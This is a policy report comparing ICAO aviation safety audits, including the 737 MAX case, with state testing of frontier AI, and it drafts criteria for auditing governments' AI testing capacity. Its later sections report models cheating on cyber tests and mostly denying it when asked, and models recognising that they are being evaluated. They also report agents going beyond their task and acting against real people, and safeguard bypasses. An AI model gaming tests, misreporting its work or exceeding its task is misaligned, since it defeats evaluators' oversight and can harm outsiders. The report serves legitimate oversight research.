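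A government with enough staff can also prepare thoroughly. US officials began getting ready for ICAO's July 2024 audit in January 2023. According to ICAO's *USOAP Audit of the United States*, they held monthly interagency meetings, made training videos for the people auditors would interview, and ran mock audits with FAA staff who were qualified ICAO auditors. They also looked for likely weaknesses and tried to correct them beforehand.

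ICAO wants governments to correct weaknesses before an audit, which is good, but the score then depends partly on how well a government finds and explains its documents. A small authority with good inspectors and a poor filing system could score worse than it deserves.

The US officials also complained about the audit itself. They said the auditors had only nine working days on site, asked for large amounts of evidence at short notice, and did not coordinate how they ran discussions or what they were looking for. They also said they had no way to settle disagreements about consistency while the team was in the country. These complaints come from the audited party, but if teams do differ in what they accept, some of the 15- or 20-point swings between audits may be due to a change of auditors.

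The agreement between ICAO and the FAA on countries such as India and Thailand is some evidence that the audits detect real weaknesses. The evidence would be stronger if their judgements were fully independent, but both use ICAO's standards, and the FAA considers ICAO's findings when deciding which countries to assess.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States has one of the highest audit scores in the world, and its regulator, the FAA, approved an aircraft design that led to two crashes. ICAO gave the country 91.13 percent in 2007, when the world average was 56. Occupational Health & Safety reported that the head of the FAA, Robert Sturgell, said the result "validates our systems approach to safety". The 2007 score was still in force when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017.

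The MAX had a new flight control function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down on its own. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

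Official investigations blamed the regulator as well as the manufacturer. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives attributed the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

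Delegation was central to the failure. The FAA lets approved companies and individuals carry out some of its certification work, and Boeing employees did much of this work on the MAX. In June 2024 the FAA had 8,371 people and organisations acting on its behalf, including 74 organisations with broad authority of the kind Boeing held.

ICAO's questions cover delegation, because a state's surveillance duties include supervising anyone it delegates to. But the audit took place in 2007, ten years before the FAA certified the MAX and two years before it gave Boeing delegated authority in the form that applied to the MAX. A score of 91 percent could also include dozens of failed questions, and the overall score doesn't show whether they concern delegation or something trivial.

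The United States had one of the safest airline industries in the world throughout this period, as its high score would suggest, so the MAX case does not make the score worthless. It does show that a regulator with a good average can fail gravely in one part of its work. Auditors examine an authority's process and records, but finding a hazard like MCAS requires rechecking the engineering.

China, the EU and many other governments grounded the MAX before the FAA did, although the American audit score had not changed. They evidently thought two similar crashes in five months were better evidence about the aircraft than anything they knew about its regulator.

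According to FAA's *Safety*, the agency has since reformed certification by delegating less to manufacturers, supervising more closely where it does delegate, and examining in detail how an aircraft's systems interact. If the reforms worked, oversight of aircraft design was better in 2024 than in 2017, yet the United States scored 89.08 percent in the 2024 audit, about two points lower than in 2007. This comparison is loose because the two audits used different sets of questions. ICAO's revision of the questions in 2020 had already changed the 2007 result to 90.9 percent without any new inspection.

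### Whether better oversight reduces accidents

Accidents are now so rare that it is hard to judge a regulator from one country's record. Between 2003 and 2007, scheduled flights had 4.5 fatal accidents per million departures in Africa and 0.5 worldwide. A country with 20,000 airline departures a year would expect one fatal accident about every 11 years at the African rate and one every 100 years at the world rate. Even at the African rate, it would have roughly a 40 percent chance of going ten years without one, so a clean decade is poor evidence of good oversight. Researchers therefore have to combine data from many countries to find any pattern.

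World totals also vary widely from year to year. Accidents on scheduled commercial flights rose from 66 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, and deaths rose from 72 to 296, according to AirlineRatings' *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus* (2025). The average audit score barely changed over the same period.

For the audit programme's 25th anniversary, ICAO plotted the number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024 alongside a projection for the same years. The projection applied the lowest accident rate of any year between 1975 and 1999 to each year's traffic. If that rate had been one fatal accident per million departures, for instance, the projection for 2024 would be about 37 fatal accidents, since there were roughly 37 million departures. Scheduled flights had ten fatal accidents that year. A large gap opens between the two lines after 1999, when compulsory audits began.

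Projecting from the lowest accident rate before 2000 means that accidents can fall below the projection only after 1999, even though the choice looks cautious. If accident rates kept falling as they had for decades, that gap would appear with or without audits. ICAO could have used the same chart to credit any other change made in 1999.

Over the same period, aircraft also acquired better warnings of nearby terrain and traffic, engines became more reliable, and airlines trained crews in better simulators. Sleiman's dissertation, *Aviation Economics* (2021), which uses American data from 1995 to 2018, described the safety gains of recent decades as "largely due to technological improvements". Sleiman assumed this rather than testing it, since the study examined competition between airlines, but the view is common and any case for audits has to address it. ICAO itself lists technology and other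 oversight measures among the causes. ICAO's chart can't be used to separate their effects, because nearly every state came under the audit programme at about the same time, leaving no large group for comparison.

In 2007 ICAO compared the results of the first 53 audits of its 2005 cycle with accident rates. It tested each critical element separately for a linear relationship with accident rates and graded the strength of the link in words. The table shows these grades, published in ICAO's *Current Status of Implementation of the Safety Critical Elements of Safety Oversight* (2008), beside the change in average scores since then.

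| Critical element | Average EI, 2014 (%) | Average EI, 2024 (%) | Gain (points) | Link to accident rates, 2007 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 | 4.4 | Weak |
| 2. Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | 9.1 | Medium |
| 3. State system and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | 11.8 | Very strong |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 | 14.7 | Medium |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | 7.9 | Medium |
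| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | 4.6 | Very strong |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | 4.5 | Very strong |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | 2.0 | Very strong |

As one would expect if oversight matters, accidents had little connection with good aviation law alone but a strong one with certifying airlines, monitoring them and making them fix problems. If the study is right, three of the four elements most closely linked to safety have been among the slowest to improve. The fourth, the state system, which covers the authority's organisation, staffing and funding, gained almost 12 points.

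But the study has serious weaknesses. ICAO's paper does not give the size of the relationships, so readers cannot judge what "very strong" means. States that are bad at surveillance also tend to be bad at enforcement, and testing one element at a time cannot separate their effects. The accident data may also have been regional rather than national, since Flight Safety Foundation (2007) described the analysis as relating accident rates to a region's lack of effective oversight. If so, there were so few regions that Africa alone could produce most of the correlation, because it had both very weak oversight and an accident rate more than three times that of any other region.

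ICAO later stated the finding with fewer qualifications. One of its safety reports, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates". By 2013 ICAO was calling the score a leading safety indicator, meaning one that gives warning before accidents happen. A correlation between scores and accidents in the same period does not establish that the score gives such warning. A better test would be whether scores from one audit cycle predicted accidents in the following years.

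The most direct independent evidence comes from Tyler Spence and colleagues at Purdue University. Spence's master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), compared how fully ICAO's member states complied with its standards with the fatality rates of their commercial aviation. States with higher compliance had lower fatality rates, and the relationship was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial operations. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) published a later version under the same title, using negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events. They again found the link with compliance, but national income and population were also associated with fatalities.

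This is better evidence than ICAO's because it considers wealth, but it still compares different countries rather than following the same ones as their oversight improves. Corruption, mountainous terrain, old aircraft and poor airports could also help explain why countries with better audits have fewer deaths. Fatality rates add some noise too, because one crash of a full airliner can outweigh years of safe flying in a small country.

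It is also hard to decide which country an accident should count against. If researchers assign deaths to the airline's home country, the 737 MAX crashes count against Indonesia and Ethiopia. Indonesian investigators did find maintenance failings behind the Lion Air crash, but both countries had also relied on an unsound American design approval. This method would make the American regulator, which scored 91 percent, look blameless.

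Economic development is the main rival explanation for the link between audit scores and safety. *Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) compared passenger deaths across groups of countries for 2008 to 2012 and found improvement among the countries that had advanced furthest in their development, but not among the least developed. Richer countries can pay for newer aircraft, better airports and inspectors, so their audit scores and accident records would improve together even if inspectors made no difference.

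However, if wealth makes flying safer partly by paying for inspectors, then controlling for wealth also removes some of the effect of oversight. Following countries whose oversight changed sharply while their income did not would help separate the two effects. Thailand after 2015 might be a candidate, although accidents are too rare for one country to settle the question.

An analysis by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, cited deficient state oversight as a contributing factor in 33 percent of commercial accidents over five years, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of safe flights took place under equally deficient regulators. If a third of all flights did, deficient oversight would be no more common in accidents than in flying generally. Analysts also look for weaknesses after a crash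 that nobody would have looked for after a safe landing. Still, the finding makes a link between deficient oversight and accidents plausible, because the analysts examined the accidents and judged that a better regulator might have prevented part of what went wrong.

There appears to be no published study of whether countries rated Category 1 under the FAA's IASA program have fewer accidents than those rated Category 2, or whether accidents decline after a downgrade. A downgrade would also complicate such a study, because the country's airlines can no longer add US flights and the FAA inspects their existing ones more often. A fall in accidents on those routes could therefore come from the American inspections rather than reform at home. Flights within the downgraded country would be a better test, since the FAA's restrictions do not apply to them.

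The claim that audits raise scores has the best support of the three, though scores rise mostly for laws, staff and guidance, and by less than the world average suggests. The claim that better oversight reduces accidents is plausible and has some statistical support, but the studies measure oversight through audit results and cannot fully separate its effect from that of national wealth. The claim that a high score means good oversight has the weakest support, because nobody has measured the quality of regulators' work independently of the audits on a large scale. The 737 MAX is a prominent example of a serious oversight failure despite a high score.

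## What governments can test in frontier AI today

Unlike aviation inspectors, most government bodies that test frontier AI models have no legal right of access to the companies that develop them. They test models with the developer's agreement and can usually do little with a bad result except report it to the developer and to their own ministers. The main exception is the European Union, whose powers are new and largely untried.

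### The main testing bodies

The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and it is still the most prominent of these bodies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. They also point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model without new legislation. The institute does not appear to be asking for this power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it does not want to impose requirements and offers to help developers agree on good practice, which might later feed into formal standards.

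In 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The latest Budget added £500 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But that sum also covers AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement gives no breakdown.

The American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The centre belongs to the Department of Commerce and works through voluntary agreements. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August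 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it has published only a few.

Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House did not immediately explain what it would measure or how it would report results, and it had still not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for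 testing AI models remains hidden*. Other governments therefore could not tell what a model had to do to pass, or whether there was a pass mark.

The administration also planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move may speed up decisions, but foreign governments would find it harder to treat an American test result as purely technical.

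The EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

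The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have published an evaluation of a frontier model under them. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they covered all of its AI work, from research funding to enforcement. That year it offered outside specialists about nine million euros in contracts to help with safety testing.

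Japan, Singapore and South Korea have smaller institutes housed in existing organisations. Japan's is in a public technology agency, Singapore's in a university research centre, and Korea's in a state-funded laboratory. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's institute a legal basis and requires developers of the largest models to manage risks and report to the science ministry, but it does not create a system for testing models before release.

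| Body | Power to require access | Staff and budget | Access before release | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025, with new money since | By agreement with developers; interrupted in autumn 2026 | Many, including results on named models |
| US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | None | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | By agreement with five developers | A few, out of more than 40 completed by May 2026 |
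| EU AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 | Over 125 staff in 2025 for all its work | No approval stage, but developers must notify the Commission of the largest models | Apparently none on a frontier model |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | None | Small unit in a public agency | Cooperation agreement with Anthropic, but no right of access | Mainly testing guides and joint exercises |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | None | University centre that began with S$50 million in 2022 | No right of access | Mainly joint exercises and research |
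| Korea AI Safety Institute | None of its own; the ministry can investigate breaches of the AI Basic Act | Small unit in a state-funded laboratory | No right of access | Mainly joint exercises and research |

The EU can legally demand access to a model but has shown little of its ability to test one. The UK has published the most detailed test results in this group but depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

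### One evaluation step by step

In April 2026 the UK institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a cyberattack by itself. Anthropic had judged the model too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to a small group of partners, who would use the model to find and fix security flaws, and to the institute.

They first used *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed program or computer to retrieve a hidden string of text. Retrieving the string proves that the break-in worked, so a computer can mark the result. The institute grades the exercises by difficulty, and no model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them.

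Isolated puzzles are a poor test of whether a model can sustain a long attack, so the testers also used a *cyber range*, a simulated company network. An attacker had to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the network, which the institute estimated would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. On a second range, which imitated industrial control systems, Mythos Preview did not complete the attack.

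The model succeeded in only three of ten attempts, and with so small a sample its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore supports only the claim that the model could take over a small, weakly protected network when somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. The institute did not conclude that the model could break into a well-defended company.

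The British government could use this to warn companies, brief ministers and improve its own defences. It had no power to delay the model or attach conditions to its release, and Anthropic had already decided to restrict it. The American government was worse prepared, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks after its release.

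### What the companies control

Testers need more than an ordinary user account, because a released model normally refuses to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and a refusal does not show that it lacks the knowledge. NIST notes that developers often give the US centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Only the developer can supply such a version of a closed model. The developer also usually runs the model on its own servers, which saves the government a great deal of money but means the company could in principle see the test questions. Some questions about weapons are secret, and the American agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

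Such access proved fragile for the UK institute in September 2026, when the White House asked the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. On 11 October, Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reported that the White House had changed its mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

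During those 17 days the institute kept the same staff, tools and budget but could not test the newest models from two of the most important developers. Testing capacity includes access to models, so a decision in another country sharply reduced the UK's capacity. An aviation authority rarely faces this problem, since the airlines it certifies are based in its own territory.

The request to the two companies was part of a wider change. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described in July how the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says a White House official denied that the government approves releases. But the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 release.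 A government without formal powers can evidently still influence a company based on its own territory, though other governments have much less leverage.

Money and expertise are also short. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A $10 million loan spread over two years brings its annual budget to about $15 million. IFP estimated in May that the centre would need $26 million to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. The president requested $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's minimal figure. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the need is nearer $100 million.

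IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and notes that senior researchers would have to be paid above the normal civil service limit. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. By IFP's formula, computing makes up roughly $6 million of the $84 million estimate, enough to run tests but not to build anything comparable to a frontier model.

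At those costs, a small state would find it hard to test alone. Even the minimal American version would cost $26 million a year. Most of that would not shrink with the country's population, because the models are the same everywhere, whereas a small aviation authority has few aircraft to inspect.

In a few subjects, companies depend on governments instead. Governments have classified knowledge about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that companies lack, so only a state can judge some of a model's answers. IFP expects the US centre to build tests for these subjects with the departments that have this knowledge.

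Any government can also test *open-weight* models without asking permission, because their developers publish the files needed to run them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A state with no company agreements could therefore study abilities close to the frontier within months of a closed model's release. That would be too late to influence the release, and nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once it is published.

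### The international network and its joint tests

Several governments pool some of this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network does not license its members or check their competence. Its most useful work for other governments has been a series of joint tests, in which several teams examine the same models and compare their findings.

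| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General academic knowledge, invented answers about a supplied text, and performance in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages, across five kinds of harm |
| July 2025 | Singapore and the United Kingdom | A mix of open-weight and closed models | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, and cybersecurity |

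Nine of the ten founding members took part in the second and third exercises. The United States was not on the published list of participants for either.

The first exercise showed that small differences in method, and in how each team hosted the model, could change the reported results. Llama's weights were public, so every team had nominally the same model. But a host may store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or add different default instructions before each question, and either can alter the answers. Teams can also phrase the questions differently or disagree on whether a partly correct answer counts.

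In the second exercise, the teams translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, so a state that tests only in English could pass a model that is less safe in its citizens' own language. The teams used another AI model as a marker, but its verdicts did not always match those of human reviewers, and its reliability also varied between languages.

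The third exercise concentrated on method because testing AI agents, which take many actions in a row with little supervision, was still new. Agents give testers more choices, and each choice can change the score. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of completing a task on any one attempt. A team that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 20 percent, while a team that allows five and counts any success will record 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Both figures are correct for the same model. The tools an agent receives, the number of steps it may take and the instructions that organise its work can also change the score.

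These exercises compared test methods and were not meant to rank the institutes. Laboratories are usually checked with a *proficiency test*, in which the examiner already knows the right answer. The network had no such answer for the models it used, so when two teams disagreed, the exercise could help explain the difference but could not establish which team was better.

Shared software removes some of these differences. The UK institute publishes its testing framework, Inspect, free of charge, and several other national institutes already use it. But sharing tests makes the institutes' results less independent, because an error in a shared test will produce the same wrong answer everywhere.

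### Cheating and test recognition

Even a careful team may be unable to tell how capable a model is. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported the results of a British test of five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A model cheats when it reaches the required result by a route the testers did not intend, for example by finding the answer in a file they left on the computer.

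The previous month METR, an American non-profit organisation that measures how long and difficult a task AI models can complete, said it could not reliably measure one model's capabilities because the model had cheated. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 25 of those 60. Its score is 60 if testers ignore the cheating and 35 if they count it as failure. The model might have solved some of the 25 without cheating, so the true figure is probably in between. Testers could block the shortcut it used and run the tasks again, but the model may find another.

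IFP points out that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, and whether a failure was due to a faulty question. A body with a few dozen staff and several new models to test each month will probably miss some improper solutions and faulty questions.

Test recognition is more troubling because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then.

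A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave better during it. But if it refuses a harmful request because it has recognised the test, the refusal does not show testers how it would respond to a customer. Aircraft testers do not face this problem, because a wing under load in a laboratory bends the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The nearest equivalent in aviation is an airline that tidies up before an inspection.

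One remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this can make them dangerous. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

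The institute described its incident as one of several across the sector. It had more money and experience than most of its counterparts, so a new testing body would probably be at greater risk of the same accident. Tighter controls also have drawbacks. Restricting an agent's internet access makes it safer to test but less like what an attacker would use, and the restrictions may help the agent detect that it is in a test.

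The British results suggest that tests also become outdated quickly, at least for hacking. No model could complete a set of expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later the success rate was 73 percent. A test that nearly every model passes can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. IFP, by contrast, expects a set of evaluations to run for many years before it needs major updates.

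### Why a state cannot certify that a model is safe

Passing a test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the test was too weak to reveal the ability. Testers who want to rule out a danger must be confident that they tried hard enough to find it, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a state runs 1,000 realistic tests and the model never does anything harmful, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence (the *p* for which (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05). If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean up to about 3,000 harmful responses a day. Running more tests could lower this limit, but the calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model cannot tell them apart.

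In its late 2025 review of frontier AI, the UK institute reported that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had examined. Developers were making this harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a general method of bypassing the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. That is progress, but a patient attacker could still spend that long.

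AI systems also change after testing. A developer may update the model, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer without supervision, and outsiders build their own software around it. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and then approve each significant modification. No government has a comparable system for frontier models, and a short pre-release test covers only the version the developer supplied.

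Most of these difficulties would remain even if every government had the EU's powers and the UK's staff. The institute's directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

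Governments have not agreed on minimum standards for frontier AI like those ICAO sets for aviation, so even with a perfect test, they would still have to decide what result is good enough. At present, a state testing body can credibly certify only which version of a model it tested, with what access and for how long, which dangerous abilities it found, and how hard it looked for others.

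## What an audit of a state's AI testing capacity would measure

An audit of a state's AI testing capacity would examine the government rather than the models, just as ICAO's teams audit civil aviation authorities rather than aircraft. The auditors would need to establish whether the state can obtain a frontier model, determine what the model can do, and act on the result. ICAO's eight critical elements would suit such an audit fairly well, because any body that inspects an industry needs legal authority, competent staff and a way to enforce its findings.

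### The critical elements in AI terms

The questions in the table below are illustrative, and no government or international organisation has adopted them. A real audit would need many more, since ICAO uses an average of about a hundred for each element. Model weights, which appear in the fifth row, are the files needed to run a model.

| Critical element | AI equivalent | Draft audit question | Evidence |
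|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | A law that gives the testing body access to models | Can the body examine a frontier model without the developer's consent? | The law, and the file on one request, from first letter to access |
| 2. Specific regulations | Binding rules on what to test and when | Do the rules define which models the state must test, for which dangers, and which results require action? | The rules, and a list of recent models with the decision on each |
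| 3. State system and functions | An independent testing body with enough people, money and computing | Does the body employ as many evaluators as it needs, free of financial ties to developers? | The staffing calculation, the payroll and the evaluators' financial declarations |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Evaluators with proven skills | Must evaluators prove their skill in each subject they test, such as cyberattacks or biology, and prove it again at set intervals? | Qualification rules, training records and marks from practical exercises |
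| 5. Guidance, tools and critical information | Written methods, test software and secure computers | Can the body store model weights and secret test questions without leaking them? | Security plans, access logs and a report from an outside team that tried to break in |
| 6. Licensing and approval | Evaluation before release | Does the body finish its evaluation, by its own written method, before a model's release? | Complete logs from two evaluations that the auditors choose |
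| 7. Surveillance | Testing after release | Does the body test a model again after a major update, or when people find new ways to use it? | The retesting schedule, a list of updates and the later reports |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Power to act on a bad result | Can the state delay, restrict or withdraw a dangerous model? | The legal power, and the records of one case from finding to decision |

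Most of today's testing bodies would fail the first and last questions. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers' consent and cannot hold back a release, although it would probably score well on its staff records and evaluation logs. The European Commission has the legal powers but no published evaluation of a frontier model to offer as evidence. An overall percentage might give the two the same score, which would do little to help a third country decide whose results to trust.

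ICAO leaves out audit questions that do not apply to a state, and an AI audit would have to do the same, because most countries have no frontier developer. States could easily exploit this rule. A state that tested only open-weight models could argue that it needs neither a right of access nor secure storage for confidential weights, and might then score highly on the few questions left. Auditors could limit this by reporting the audit's scope next to the score.

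The third element needs more adaptation than the others. ICAO requires states to give their oversight staff guidance on ethics and conflicts of interest, but only recommends that they pay enough to recruit and keep qualified people. Conflicts of interest and recruitment are both worse problems in AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that assessors may come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell, or may later take a job at a company they have assessed. The paper is about private assessors, but state testing bodies recruit from the same small group of people. Auditors would therefore have to check evaluators' financial declarations as well as their qualifications.

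The first practical objection is that much of this evidence is secret. Evaluation logs could reveal what an unreleased model can do, and if the AI scheme copied ICAO's rule on nationality, foreigners would read them. A state's test questions about weapons may also be classified.

Canada's AI safety institute has suggested a compromise for published results, in which evaluators give "enough information for results to be understood, trusted, and used responsibly", according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the site of Canada's innovation department (ISED). A summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) adds that evaluators should be clear about their purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions on weapons and ways around a model's safeguards. This would work for the written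 parts of an audit, but an auditor cannot judge the quality of test questions without seeing them.

Koivula and Tlaie propose secure sandboxes (isolated computers) and encrypted analysis for assessors who work on company models. State auditors could similarly read logs on the testing body's own machines and take away only their verdicts. They could also ask for logs on a model that the developer has since replaced. These contain fewer commercial secrets, but they show how the testing team worked at the time, not how it works now.

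The security of the testing body itself would be the hardest part to audit, because auditors would need details of its defences that would also be useful to a spy. Some governments will refuse to share them. ICAO's practice is to count missing evidence as a deficiency. An AI audit would do better to have a separate mark for "not verified", so that readers can distinguish a state that failed from one that refused access.

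### What the questions would rest on

ICAO issues a finding when a state falls short of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's standards, procedures or guidance, or accepted industry practice. A government that disputes the finding can look up the rule. If an AI auditor marked a state "not satisfactory" on the second question in the table, the auditor could not cite a rule the state had broken, because none currently exists. Three sets of documents come closest to providing one.

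The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers evaluations of models that fall under the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires these evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first testing guidance from the international network of AI institutes. A test has internal validity if its score reflects the ability being tested rather than a flaw in the test. It has external validity if the result holds in real use, and it is reproducible if another team can get the same result. An auditor could reasonably expect a state's evaluations to have these three qualities, but would still have to decide how much evidence of each was enough.

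The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets general competence requirements for laboratories, whatever they test. Related standards cover the organisations that accredit laboratories (ISO/IEC 17011) and those that run proficiency tests (ISO/IEC 17043). These standards provide well-tried ways to check testers, but they would not help an auditor decide whether a team had tried hard enough to draw out a model's knowledge of pathogens.

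The network's guidance, finished in July 2026, is the most specific of the three. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. Auditors could turn some of its advice directly into questions. For example, evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a model's performance should not report a score on the questions they used to do so, because that score will be too high. With 100 questions, they might explore with three, tune their prompts on 75, and report only the result on the remaining 22. An auditor could check this from the logs in an afternoon. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to keep full logs, record the exact version of the model and who hosted it, compare a sample of the AI marker's verdicts with human ones, and publish the uncertainty in their results.

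However, the guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret the result. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments by subject experts, and studies of how a model tends to behave or how much it helps people cause harm. Governments care most about these tests. The guidance would not cover most of the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack with Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI says the network intends to work on agents next.

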